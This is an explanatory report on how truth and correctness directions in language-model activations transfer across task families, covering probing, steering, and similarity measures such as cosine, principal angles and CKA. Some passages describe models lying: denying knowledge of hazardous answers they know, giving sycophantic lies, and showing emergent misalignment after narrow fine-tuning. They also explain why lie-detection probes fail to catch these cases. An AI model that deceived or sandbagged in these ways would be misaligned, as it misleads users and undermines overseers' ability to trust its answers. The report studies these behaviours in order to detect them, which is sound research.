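# Shared and Task-Specific Directions in Language Model Activations, and What They Say About Transfer

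## What are directions, task families and transfer?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one piece at a time. To make each prediction, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Each list can be treated as a point in a space of several thousand dimensions, and a direction in that space is a line along which some property of the text changes. For example, true statements might tend to lie further along the line than false ones. Some directions separate true statements from false ones on many kinds of task, while others do so on only one. Researchers want to know which directions work across tasks because they already use such directions to detect false answers and lies and to change how a model behaves.

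### Activations and the residual stream

A model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a starting vector for each token in a table learned during training. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave the account of this process that most later work follows. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on one token at a time. Both parts read the token's vector and add their result back to it. Leaving out a rescaling step:

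vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention output + feed-forward output

This running sum is the residual stream. In this report, an activation is the value of the residual stream at one layer for one token. Many papers call this a hidden state. It has 4,096 numbers in Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, and 8,192 in the larger Llama 3.3 70B. Because each layer adds to the residual stream, a vector that a researcher adds at one layer carries on to every later layer, as *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) explains.

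The individual numbers in an activation may not mean anything on their own. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole activation space and adjusting the layers to match would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Researchers therefore look for directions, which combine many of the numbers, and subspaces, which contain all the combinations of a few directions.

Researchers also have to decide which token and which layer to read. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) chose these by experiment. They gave a model the false statement that Chicago is in Canada, then swapped in activations, one at a time, from a run in which the city was Toronto. Some swaps made the model more likely to answer "TRUE". One group of these was at the statement's last word and its full stop, so they looked there for a representation of truth. Other studies average activations over all the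 tokens of an answer.

### Three ways to obtain a direction

Suppose a researcher has activations for a few hundred sentences of the form "The city of X is in Y", some true and some false. A direction w gives each activation h a score, w·h, which is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries. A classifier that uses this score is called a linear probe. Researchers commonly choose w in one of three ways.

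**Difference of class means.** Average the activations of the true sentences (μ₁), average those of the false ones (μ₀), and subtract:

w = μ₁ − μ₀

**Linear discriminant analysis.** The mean difference ignores how widely the examples of a single class scatter. The within-class covariance Σ records that scatter, dimension by dimension and for every pair of dimensions, and the discriminant corrects for it:

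w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

In a two-dimensional example, the class means lie 2 apart along the first dimension and 1 apart along the second, so the mean difference is (2, 1). Within each class, the variance is 16 along the first dimension and 1 along the second, and the dimensions are uncorrelated. The discriminant divides each entry of the mean difference by the variance in that dimension, giving (0.125, 1). This direction is 56 degrees from the mean difference and puts little weight on the noisy first dimension.

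**Logistic regression.** Here an optimiser searches for the w and the offset b that best predict the labels. With y = +1 for true sentences and −1 for false ones, it minimises

average of log(1 + exp(−y(w·h + b))) + (λ/2)‖w‖²

where the last term keeps w from growing too large. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, trained their probes with this formula on the activation at the end of the model's answer.

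The three methods can give different directions for the same data, so two laboratories can start from the same sentences and report different vectors as "the truth direction". Logistic regression and the discriminant give the same direction if both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance and the data are unlimited. Real datasets usually have fewer examples than an activation has dimensions, so Σ has no inverse and the discriminant can't be computed directly. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) therefore adds a multiple of the identity matrix to Σ. A small multiple keeps most of the correction for scatter, but a very large one brings the direction back to the plain mean difference. Marks and Tegmark show that in logistic regression, the fitted w can tilt away from the truth direction to avoid interference from a second property of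 the sentences, if that property varies along a direction not at right angles to truth.

### Scoring a probe

Most of these studies measure a probe by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. For example, a probe for false statements might give three false statements the scores 2.1, 1.4 and 0.3, and three true ones 0.9, −0.2 and −1.0. The false statement scores higher in eight of the nine possible false-true pairs, all except 0.3 against 0.9, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. In the two-dimensional case above, with bell-shaped classes, the mean difference has an AUROC of 0.67 and the discriminant 0.79.

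Two features of AUROC matter when a probe is used on a new task. First, an AUROC well below 0.5 means that the probe ranks the examples backwards. Its scores still contain the information, but a user who doesn't know to flip the sign will trust the wrong answers. Second, AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Adding 3 to all six scores leaves it at 0.89, but an alarm set to go off at 1.0 would then flag every true statement as well.

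### Task families

A task family is a group of tasks that a study treats as alike. The model does not determine the grouping, and researchers group tasks in quite different ways.

Azizian and colleagues use seven question-answering datasets, including general trivia, biology and school arithmetic, so their families differ mainly by subject and by the reasoning involved. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) groups twelve small tasks by operation, such as looking up a fact, inflecting a word or manipulating letters. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) divides question answering alone into six settings by answer format, such as multiple choice, open-ended and conversational. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) separates five kinds of truth (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical) and adds families defined by the reason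 for the lie, such as sycophantic lying, in which a model drops its own answer to agree with the user.

Whether a result counts as transfer between task families can depend on how the families are defined, so a claim of transfer means little without that definition. *Rift* (2026) reports that a probe trained on lies about geography perfectly separated lies about science and history from honest answers. If families are defined by subject, this is transfer between three families. But every lie in the experiment came from the same role-play prompt and every honest answer from a short direct question, so if families are defined by format, there was only one, and the probe may have learned to recognise the prompt. Fine-tuning results can depend on the definition too. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) describes models fine-tuned on misaligned responses from a single subject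 and a single task. Their misaligned behaviour remained substantial when the subject changed but fell sharply when the task changed.

### Three meanings of transfer

Every kind of transfer has a source, the task family that a direction or training set came from, and a target, the family on which someone then tries it. Kinds of transfer differ in what is carried from source to target.

*Probe transfer* means that a probe trained on the source also classifies correctly on the target. Azizian and colleagues found that probes for correct answers transferred among three factual-recall datasets but did much worse on mathematics.

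*Steering transfer* means that a vector obtained from the source changes behaviour as intended on the target when added to the model's activations. Nadaf tested a mild form of this, transfer between different prompt wordings for the same task. In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, vectors for forming the past tense gave 89% accuracy on the wording they came from and 79% on other wordings. Between task families, steering can give a worse result than no steering. When Ying and colleagues steered a model on factual questions with a direction taken from sycophantic lying, its preference for the correct answer over a wrong one weakened.

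*Training transfer* means that training the model itself on the source changes its performance or conduct on the target. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, trained models on one science topic, tested them on another, and expressed the result as a share of what direct training would have achieved:

transfer = (source-trained accuracy − base accuracy) / (target-trained accuracy − base accuracy)

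with all three accuracies measured on the target. If the untrained model scores 40%, the source-trained one 52% and the target-trained one 60%, the transfer is 12/20, or 60%. Conduct can spread in the same way. The best-known case is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task such as writing insecure code leads to bad behaviour in unrelated areas. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, looked for it in 12 open models and conclude that it appears late in training and that stopping early can often avoid it.

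Success at one of these does not guarantee success at another. Even within a single task family, a direction that works for probing may not work for steering. A probe can use anything that helps to sort the examples, including a component that only cancels noise. In the two-dimensional case, the discriminant gives the second dimension a large weight because it has little noise, although the classes differ more along the first. If later layers respond to the first dimension, steering along the discriminant will have very little effect.

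Sadeghi and Becker compared the best probe directions with mean-difference directions in three models, using steering strengths that disturbed the models' predictions on neutral text equally. Across truthfulness and sentiment, the best probes reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, against 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. For sentiment, steering along the best probe worked about as well as steering along the mean difference, but for truthfulness it had only 21 to 64% of the effect. A good AUROC on a new task family is therefore weak evidence that the same vector will change behaviour there.

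Conversely, in 10 of Nadaf's 72 combinations of task and model, a vector steered the model successfully even though the logit lens did not recover the correct answer at any layer. The logit lens applies the model's own output step to its intermediate activations. A trained probe might have found the answer where the logit lens did not, which weakens this evidence.

Training changes a model's weights, so it can also move directions measured beforehand. Ying and colleagues compared base models with the chat models built from them. In Llama 70B, probes trained on ordinary true and false statements detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 before chat training and 0.62 after it.

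### Whether a detector can be trusted on a kind of task it never saw

The practical importance of transfer is clearest for probes that detect false statements. Running a probe takes very little compute, just one vector multiplication per token or answer, and an undetected falsehood in medicine or law can do serious harm. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) built probes that flag invented names, dates and citations as a model writes. The linear version reached an AUROC of 0.87 on long answers from Llama 3.3 70B. The probes also detected wrong answers to mathematics problems, although they had not been trained on such problems. Probes trained on long answers worked well on short ones, but probes trained on short answers did not match their performance on long ones.

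Those probes are meant to detect hallucinations, where the model may not know the right answer. A lie is an assertion that the model believes to be false, and researchers usually take the model's belief to be whatever it asserts consistently when nothing pushes it to lie. Lie detectors have transferred poorly. According to *Did you lie?* (2026), two established types performed near chance in many settings on Liars' Bench, a test collection of lies and honest answers.

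*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) examines the benchmark's hardest set, in which a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question although earlier tests showed that it knows. A standard probe on Llama 3.3 70B, trained on statements made under honest and deceptive instructions, had an AUROC of 0.12 on this set, so it usually scored honest answers as more deceptive than lies. A probe trained the same way on activations from the model's middle layer ranked the answers well but caught none of the lies at the benchmark's alarm threshold.

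Part of the difficulty is that a probe can learn any feature that separates its training examples. Earlier probes have relied on negation, writing style, or how probable the text is. In the hazardous-question set, 125 of Llama's 139 lies are denials of knowledge, and a rule that ignores activations and checks only whether a reply contains such a denial scores 0.916. That rule cannot distinguish a false "I do not know" from a sincere one. People who deploy a detector rarely have labelled examples of the lies it will encounter, so a failure like this can go unnoticed until it causes harm. Ying and colleagues recommend training on the most varied data available, but warn that a new kind of deception may still go undetected.

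## How is the difference between two task families measured?

Suppose one direction separates true from false statements about cities, and another separates right from wrong answers in arithmetic. Scoring the arithmetic answers with the city direction shows whether that one probe transfers, but not why. To find out why, researchers measure how the activations of the two families are arranged relative to each other. They have six main measures, several of them from neuroscience, where laboratories compare the activity of the same neurons in two situations. All six describe geometry, and only experiments can show whether they predict probe transfer, steering transfer or training transfer.

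### Cosine similarity and its chance level

The simplest measure compares two directions by the angle between them:

cos(w₁, w₂) = (w₁·w₂) / (‖w₁‖ ‖w₂‖)

The cosine between the two families' directions is 1 if they coincide, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they are opposite. If they are opposite, a probe from one family will rank the other family's examples backwards. Both directions should come from the same method, because a mean difference and a discriminant can give different directions even for the same data.

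A cosine is hard to interpret without knowing what value to expect by chance. The cosine between two random vectors in d dimensions averages 0, with a standard deviation of about 1/√d, which is 0.016 for the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B. A cosine of 0.1 is therefore more than six standard deviations above chance, even though the two directions are 84 degrees apart.

This calculation assumes that the vectors are equally likely to point in any direction. Real activations vary much more along some dimensions than others, and so do directions computed from them. If the variation is concentrated in the equivalent of 25 dimensions, the cosine between unrelated directions has a standard deviation of about 1/√25, or 0.2, so a cosine of 0.3 would be unremarkable. A safer baseline is the range of cosines produced by shuffling the true and false labels within each family and recomputing both directions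 many times.

The cosine also counts every dimension equally, even one along which the target's activations hardly vary. For example, a source direction (1, 3) and a target direction (1, 0) have a cosine of 0.32. But if all the target's activations have the same value in the second dimension, both directions rank the target's examples identically and the source probe transfers perfectly. Mahalanobis cosine similarity accounts for this by weighting dimensions by the target's variation.

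### How noise lowers a cosine

A direction estimated from a few hundred examples contains noise. Treat each estimate as the true direction plus an independent random error. In a space of many dimensions, the errors are nearly at right angles to the true directions and to each other, so they lengthen the estimates and add almost nothing to the dot product. The cosine shrinks, an effect that statisticians call attenuation:

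observed cosine ≈ true cosine × √(r₁r₂)

Here r₁ is the cosine between two independent estimates of the first direction, and r₂ is the same for the second.

Suppose that, for each family, two estimates of the same direction have a cosine of only 0.3. Even if the two families have exactly the same true direction, the observed cosine between them will be about √(0.3 × 0.3) = 0.3, which corresponds to an angle of 73 degrees. Dividing the observed cosine by √(r₁r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the cosines between repeat estimates for each family, corrects for this. An observed cosine of 0.15 would then suggest a true cosine of 0.5.

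The easiest way to get repeat estimates is to split the data in half. Each half is noisier than the whole, so the formula 2r/(1 + r) is used to convert the agreement between halves, r, into the agreement expected between two estimates from full-sized samples. If r is 0.3, for example, the full-sized estimates would agree at 0.46. The formula corrects only for random error. If the true sentences in a dataset tend to be longer than the false ones, both halves will give a direction that partly tracks length, and r will be high despite this shared error.

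This kind of correction also works for other similarity scores. In *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, Picozzi (2026) compared how models and people complete the same 512 sentences and reported a reliability-corrected alignment of about 0.82 to 0.85 across six model sizes.

### Principal angles between subspaces

A property may vary along several directions within one family. Researchers then compare subspaces, using principal angles:

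1. For each family, collect k directions and convert them to an orthonormal basis, which means k vectors of length 1 at right angles to one another that span the same subspace. Write them as the columns of Q_A and Q_B.
2. Multiply the two, M = Q_AᵀQ_B. Each entry of this k × k matrix is the cosine between one basis vector of A and one of B.
3. Compute the singular values s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … of M. The principal angles are θᵢ = arccos(sᵢ).

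The first singular value is the largest cosine between any vector in A and any vector in B. The second is the largest cosine among vectors at right angles to that first pair, and so on. For example, let A be spanned by the first two axes of a four-dimensional space, and B by (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8, 0). Then M has 1 and 0.6 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The angles are 0 and 53 degrees, which means the families share one direction and partly share another.

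The overlap expected by chance rises with the subspace dimension k, because larger subspaces offer more pairs of vectors to match. For two random 50-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space, the first singular value is about 0.22, compared with 0.016 expected for two random vectors. If k is more than half the dimension d of the full space, the subspaces must share at least one direction, so the first angle is always zero.

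Principal angles compare whole subspaces, so they don't show which direction within a subspace a feature varies along. If truth varies along the first axis of a plane in one family and along the second axis of the same plane in another, both principal angles are zero, but a probe trained on one family is useless on the other. Principal angles also ignore sign, so two exactly opposite directions have an angle of zero.

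Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), an older statistical method, applies the same procedure to basis vectors with one entry per example instead of one per activation dimension. But with 1,000 examples and 4,096 dimensions, the activations of either family can span the entire 1,000-dimensional example space, and CCA then gives a perfect score whatever the activations contain. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) identifies this problem and proves that it affects every measure that is unchanged by any invertible linear transformation of the activations.

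### Containment

Principal angles treat all directions in a subspace alike, however much the activations vary along them. Containment takes the amount of variation into account. It is the share of one family's variance that lies in the other family's subspace. Elsayed, Lara and colleagues (2016), in *Reorganization between preparatory and movement population responses in motor cortex*, use a version called the alignment index:

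alignment of A with B = trace(D_BᵀC_A D_B) / (σ₁ + … + σ_k)

C_A is the covariance of A's activations, and the columns of D_B are B's top k principal components, the directions along which B's activations vary most. The numerator is the variance of A that falls in B's subspace. The denominator is the most variance of A that any k-dimensional subspace could capture, which is the sum of the variances along A's own top k principal components. The index therefore runs from 0 to 1. Swapping A and B can change it. For example, if A varies in only two dimensions and B varies in those two and eight others, B's subspace can capture all of A's variance while A's subspace misses much of B's.

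Elsayed and colleagues recorded from 225 neurons in the motor cortex of two monkeys as they prepared to reach for a target and then reached. Most of the neurons were active in both periods, but the index was close to zero with k = 10. It was lower than for random subspaces matched to the covariance of the recordings, which are a stricter baseline than subspaces drawn evenly from all directions. Activity in the two periods was still closely related, since a linear map from the preparatory subspace predicted activity in the movement subspace. Two task families can therefore have related activations even when the index is low. A probe trained on the first family might fail on the second but work after such a map is applied to the second family's activations.

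A high index can also be misleading. Suppose family A's activations have a variance of 9 along one dimension and 1 along another, and B's top component lies along the first. With k = 1, the index is 9/9 = 1. But if true and false examples in A differ only along the second dimension, the truth direction lies entirely outside B's subspace.

### Comparing whole representations

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) drops directions altogether and compares distances between inputs. As Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014) explain in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, it characterises a representation by the matrix of distances between the response patterns to a set of inputs:

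Dᵢⱼ = distance between the activations for inputs i and j

The researcher computes this matrix for each representation and correlates the corresponding entries, often by rank.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues introduced for comparing neural networks, uses dot products in place of distances. Let X and Y hold the two sets of activations, with one row per input and each column centred on zero. Then

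CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. This is the linear version of CKA. It equals the cosine between two n × n tables, one for each representation, that list the dot products between all pairs of inputs.

Both methods match activations input by input, so the two sets of activations must come from the same inputs. This makes the methods awkward for comparing task families, because a statement about Chicago has no natural counterpart among algebra problems. Researchers can instead use them to compare two models, two layers, or the same inputs under two instructions.

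A perfect centered kernel alignment (CKA) score doesn't imply that a probe will transfer. CKA stays the same if all the activations in one set shift by a constant vector, rotate together or grow by a common factor. For example, the second instruction might rotate the activations so that truth varies along a different dimension than under the first. CKA would then be exactly 1, but a probe trained under the first instruction would do no better than chance under the second.

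In *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026) gave six language and vision-language models the same texts or images with different questions, such as what a story is about and what emotion it expresses. They then fitted maps from the activations under one question to those under the other. Shifts, rotations and uniform scaling, none of which CKA detects, explained much of the change. Replacing one layer's activations with versions mapped in only these ways brought the answers closer to those for the second question. But only a map that could also mix dimensions freely came close to reproducing how the inputs were arranged by task under the second question.

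A low CKA is also hard to interpret for other reasons. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) shows that scaling features unequally, or duplicating some of them, can lower the score of representations that otherwise match. According to a derivation in *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025), strong irrelevant noise in one of two otherwise identical representations also reduces CKA, to the order of √(k/P) or less, where k is the number of signal dimensions and P the number of inputs. For a four-dimensional signal and 400 inputs, that is about 0.1. The attenuation correction for cosines has no exact equivalent for CKA, and *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) notes that CKA has no unbiased estimator.

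### The parallelism score

The parallelism score tests whether the same contrast points the same way in two contexts. With one contrast and two task families, it is the cosine between the mean difference in family A, u_A, and the mean difference in family B, u_B:

parallelism = cos(u_A, u_B)

With more than two contexts, the score is the average cosine over all pairs of contexts. *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* (Bernardi, Benna and colleagues, 2020) introduced the score in a study of monkeys that had learned to respond to four images under two different sets of rules, with no signal when the rules changed. The researchers did not assume which conditions to pair across the two contexts, so they tried all 24 pairings and kept the highest score. Picking the maximum raises the score even for random data, so they compared the result with scores from shuffled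 trials.

Because the score uses only directions, it leaves out how far apart the classes are and how much they scatter. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, a theory of how training makes such directions parallel, derive what that omission means for probe transfer. If a probe uses the direction u_A and the scores in family B are bell-shaped, its error rate on B is approximately

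error ≈ Φ(−parallelism × ‖u_B‖ / 2σ_B)

where σ_B is the spread of B's scores within a class and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a parallelism of 0.5, the probe makes 16% errors if B's class means lie four standard deviations apart, and 40% if they lie one apart. The formula also puts the threshold midway between B's own class means. Someone with no labelled examples from B cannot place it there, and may do worse.

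### Why a cluster plot does not show directions

Many papers project activations from several task families onto two dimensions and colour the points by family. Separate clusters in such a plot don't show that the families use different directions, because a cluster's position is independent of the direction of a contrast inside it.

Two task families can form distant clusters in a plot of activations and still share a truth direction, or overlap and have different ones. If the true and false examples of one family centre on (10, 1) and (10, −1), and those of a second on (−10, 1) and (−10, −1), the clusters are 20 units apart. The difference between true and false is (0, 2) in both, so the cosine is 1 and a probe trained on either family ranks the other's examples correctly. If the first family instead centres on (1, 0) for true and (−1, 0) for false, and the second on (0, 1) and (0, −1),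 the clusters overlap but their truth directions are at right angles. A plot of real activations also leaves out thousands of dimensions, and the difference between true and false may lie in one of them.

Looking only for clusters would have led to the same mistake in the experiment by Bernardi and colleagues. Just before an image appeared, a decoder trained on some conditions could identify the current set of rules in conditions left out of its training, using activity from any of the three brain areas they recorded. A search for clusters would have found the shared representation of the rules in the hippocampus but missed it in the two prefrontal areas, where the coding directions were parallel but the conditions did not cluster.

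A family's position still matters for a probe with a fixed alarm threshold. If the truth direction in the first example were tilted slightly towards the horizontal, the 20-unit gap would shift every score in one family by a constant, and a threshold set on the other family could be useless for it.

### Effective dimensionality

A family's activations may spread over hundreds of dimensions or lie almost along a line. The participation ratio turns the variances λ₁, λ₂, … along the principal components into an effective number of dimensions:

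participation ratio = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Four equal variances give a participation ratio of exactly 4. One variance of 100 and ten variances of 1 give 110²/10,010, or about 1.2. The chance level for cosines between directions drawn from such data is a standard deviation of about one over the square root of the participation ratio, so a ratio of 25 gives the figure of 0.2 above.

Other definitions of effective dimension give different counts. Picozzi sums λ/(λ + α) over the directions, so a direction counts almost fully if its λ is well above a chosen level α and hardly at all if its λ is well below. With α = 1 and the eleven variances from the last example as the λ values, this formula gives about 6 dimensions instead of 1.2. Picozzi's own λ values measure how strongly each direction affects the model's output, rather than its variance, so two papers that both report an effective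 dimension may be reporting different quantities.

The dimension count describes each family separately, and two families with the same count can occupy entirely different dimensions. *Optimal anticipatory control as a theory of motor preparation* reports participation ratios for one monkey's motor cortex of about 8 during preparation and about 7 during movement, but the main components of each period captured little of the variance in the other.

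### How a few dimensions can dominate

Language models often have a few activation dimensions with much larger values than the rest. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, called these rogue dimensions and measured their effect in four early transformer models, each with 768 dimensions. In the last layer of one of the models, XLNet, a single dimension averaged 180 while the others averaged about −0.08. In the two layers before that, one dimension accounted for at least 99% of the average cosine similarity between randomly chosen tokens.

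Those cosines compared activations rather than directions. Subtracting one class mean from another removes a constant offset, so a dimension that is always near 180 does not distort the difference. But the rogue dimensions also had unusually high variance, which subtraction does not remove. When Timkey and van Schijndel deleted the top dimension from XLNet's last layer, cosines computed from the remaining 767 dimensions explained less than 3% of the variation in the original cosines.

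The same thing can happen when comparing truth directions. Suppose the mean differences of two families are (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1), where the first dimension tracks sentence length and each of the other two tracks truth in one family. The cosine is 0.99, although the families share no truth direction. Principal angles give every basis vector equal weight, but researchers often build the subspaces from the components with the most variance, and this selects nuisance dimensions first. Large components also have more influence on containment, which sums variances, and on RSA, where they contribute most of each distance.

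High-variance components have an especially large influence on CKA because its formula in effect squares the variances. Suppose two representations share one component with a variance of 100, and each has a second component of its own with a variance of 10. Their CKA is 100²/(100² + 10²), or 0.99. It would be this high even if all the information about the task were in the second components, which have nothing in common.

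High-variance dimensions would be less of a problem if the model relied on them most. Timkey and van Schijndel tested this by setting each dimension to zero and measuring how far the predicted word probabilities moved. The dimensions that dominated cosine similarity did not have a correspondingly large effect on the predictions, though the mismatch was smaller in BERT's last layer. They then standardised each dimension by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, and the cosines agreed better with human judgements of word similarity. Standardising doesn't help if the dominant direction is spread over many correlated dimensions. Rescaling along principal components does, but it also magnifies components that contain mostly noise.

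### Similar representations and similar behaviour

Even a measure without these faults would describe only activations, and what a model does also depends on how its later layers use them. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, prove that very different activations can produce the same output in a network with two linear layers, which is simple enough to solve exactly. If W₁ is replaced by QW₁ and W₂ by W₂Q⁻¹, for any invertible matrix Q, the output W₂W₁x is unchanged, but the hidden activations become QW₁x, which can look completely different. For a network that had learned to place items in a hierarchy, they found weights that solved the task perfectly while the hidden activations formed the outline of an elephant. The same activations can also support different functions when the second layer differs.

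The result does not show how much of this freedom trained networks use. Requiring the smallest possible weights completely determines how similar the representations of different inputs are, and so ties those similarities to the task. Requiring the network to tolerate noise in its weights also restricts the representation, but requiring it to generalise well or tolerate noisy inputs does not. Simulations of nonlinear networks gave consistent results.

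*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes training language models to have low CKA with each other in order to make them differ. The CKA fell, but the models still behaved very similarly. CKA between their gradients for next-word prediction stayed high, so the training had changed the form of the activations much more than what the models computed.

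*Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared 14 models in pairs on 800 reasoning problems and found a naturally occurring mismatch between CKA and the models' answers. CKA averaged 0.951 where two models gave different answers and 0.906 where they gave the same one. Untrained models had a higher CKA with each other (0.864) than trained models did (0.612), which suggests that much of the similarity comes from architecture. The difference between 0.951 and 0.906 is harder to interpret, because CKA depends on sample size and the number of problems in each group varied from pair to pair. CKA was also higher for problems that most models failed, except in mathematics, where it was higher for the easy ones.

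*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) uses a stricter definition of similarity, under which two representations are similar only if they are equally good for reconstructing the input. Representations that meet this definition are guaranteed to be functionally similar for every task that can be derived from the input. Functional similarity on one task does not guarantee similarity in this stricter sense, because two representations can serve the task equally well but discard different irrelevant details. The guarantee is about the information that a decoder could extract, so it does not contradict the proof by Braun and colleagues, which is about what a network's own output layer does with its activations.

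Ordinary similarity scores can still be related to behaviour in practice. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) reports that when two models brainstormed together, pairs with more similar representations gave less novel joint responses. Representational similarity was a stronger predictor than whether the models shared a family or a tokenizer. This is a correlation across pairs of existing models, which usually have similar training data as well.

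Comparing outputs avoids the freedom that Braun and colleagues describe. Picozzi measured the distances between a model's next-word probabilities in different contexts, then checked whether other models ranked the same pairs of contexts by distance in the same order. Across ten models, the average rank agreement was 0.88, compared with 0.62 for activations from the middle layers. When Picozzi transformed the activations in ways that left behaviour unchanged, agreement between activations fell steadily, while agreement between outputs stayed the same. However, output distances cannot replace the other measures, because they do not identify a direction in the activations that a probe could read.

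## Does a correct answer look the same inside the model on every kind of task?

In most experiments, a probe that picks out a model's wrong answers to trivia questions does not also catch its mistakes in biology and arithmetic. It would catch them if correct and incorrect answers differed along the same direction on every kind of task. Probes for correctness usually transfer among tasks that call for recalling general facts, but do badly between those tasks and specialised or mathematical ones. Some researchers conclude that models have unrelated directions for correctness on different tasks. That conclusion is less certain than the transfer failures themselves, because the angle between two probes also depends on the layer, the prompt and the amount of training data.

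### Early claims of a single truth direction

The first studies used statements that researchers had written rather than answers that a model had given. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained a small neural network to classify statements on several topics as true or false from a model's activations, and it also worked on a topic they had left out of training. When Levinstein and Herrmann inserted "not" into such statements, the classifier's accuracy fell by roughly 20%. They concluded that it had learned a feature that correlated with truth only in its training data.

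Marks and Tegmark answered part of this objection by training probes on statements together with their opposites. One training set paired comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" with the matching "smaller than" sentences. In the two larger Llama 2 models, probes trained on this set were over 95% accurate on statements about the meaning of Spanish words. But Marks and Tegmark left question answering out of their definition of truth, so this result does not cover the correctness of a model's own answers.

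Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained why negation causes trouble. They approximated the activation for a statement as

activation ≈ topic mean + τ t_G + τ p t_P

where τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. The general direction t_G points from false to true in both kinds of statement, while t_P reverses under negation. The difference between true and false is therefore 2(t_G + t_P) for plain statements and 2(t_G − t_P) for negated ones. A probe trained only on plain statements learns the sum t_G + t_P, and the second part works against it on negated ones. Training on both kinds separates the two parts, and t_G alone then had an AUROC of 0.98 on plain and negated statements together. The title refers to the fact that the same pair of directions turned up in several families of models.

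### The result depends on the layer

Bürger and colleagues took activations from a single layer of each model, layer 12 in Llama 3 8B. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B. From layer 4 onwards, probes trained on plain statements about cities were almost perfect on other plain statements. On negated statements, the probes from layer 4 to layer 10 ranked nearly every true statement below the false ones, with an AUROC close to 0. By the middle layers, probes trained the same way ranked both kinds of statement correctly.

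The formula above accounts for this. If t_G and t_P are at right angles, the cosine between the truth direction for plain statements and the one for negated statements is

cosine = (‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖²) / (‖t_G‖² + ‖t_P‖²)

At layer 7, t_P explained about 38% of the variance related to truth and t_G about 10%. Using those shares as their squared lengths gives a cosine of −0.58 between the truth directions for plain and negated statements. At layer 12 each explained about 33%, which gives a cosine of 0. By layer 16 t_G was larger, so the cosine was positive. Marks and Tegmark had already seen the two directions go from opposite to orthogonal to aligned across the layers of Llama 2 13B in their plots. A researcher would therefore report orthogonal directions at layer 12 but a shared direction a few layers later.

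Probes for the truth of sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" became accurate at much later layers than probes for facts about cities. At layer 25, a probe trained on these one-step sums had an average AUROC of 0.96 on plain, negated and paired statements about cities. So for statements the model did not write, a direction found in simple arithmetic can also distinguish true from false claims about cities.

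### Seven tasks and the model's own answers

Results are worse when the probe judges an answer the model itself produced. A model that gives a wrong answer may have no better one available, so the probe may have to rely on signs of uncertainty or faulty calculation, which could differ between tasks. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, had already found weaker transfer to trivia and exam questions than to logical variants of simple statements.

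The most systematic test is by Azizian and colleagues, who used three models: Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Phi 4 Mini. Each model answered questions from seven datasets:

- Natural Questions, SimpleQA and TriviaQA, on general knowledge
- SQuAD, on the content of a passage
- BioASQ, on biology
- SVAMP, on simple arithmetic
- GSM8K, on longer mathematical word problems

A second language model marked every answer right or wrong against a reference answer. For each dataset, Azizian and colleagues trained a probe to predict these marks and tested it on all seven datasets. They did this at both the last layer and three-quarters of the way through the model, and got similar results. Both layers are past the depth at which negation stops causing problems in Llama.

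Probes transferred among the three general-knowledge datasets. They transferred poorly between those datasets and the biology and two mathematical ones, and accuracy also dropped considerably for most other combinations. The angles between probes followed a similar pattern. In Qwen, the cosine between the TriviaQA and Natural Questions probes was above 0.7, but most pairs were below 0.5. Across pairs of datasets, probes with a higher cosine tended to lose less AUROC relative to the target dataset's own probe, with a correlation of 0.59.

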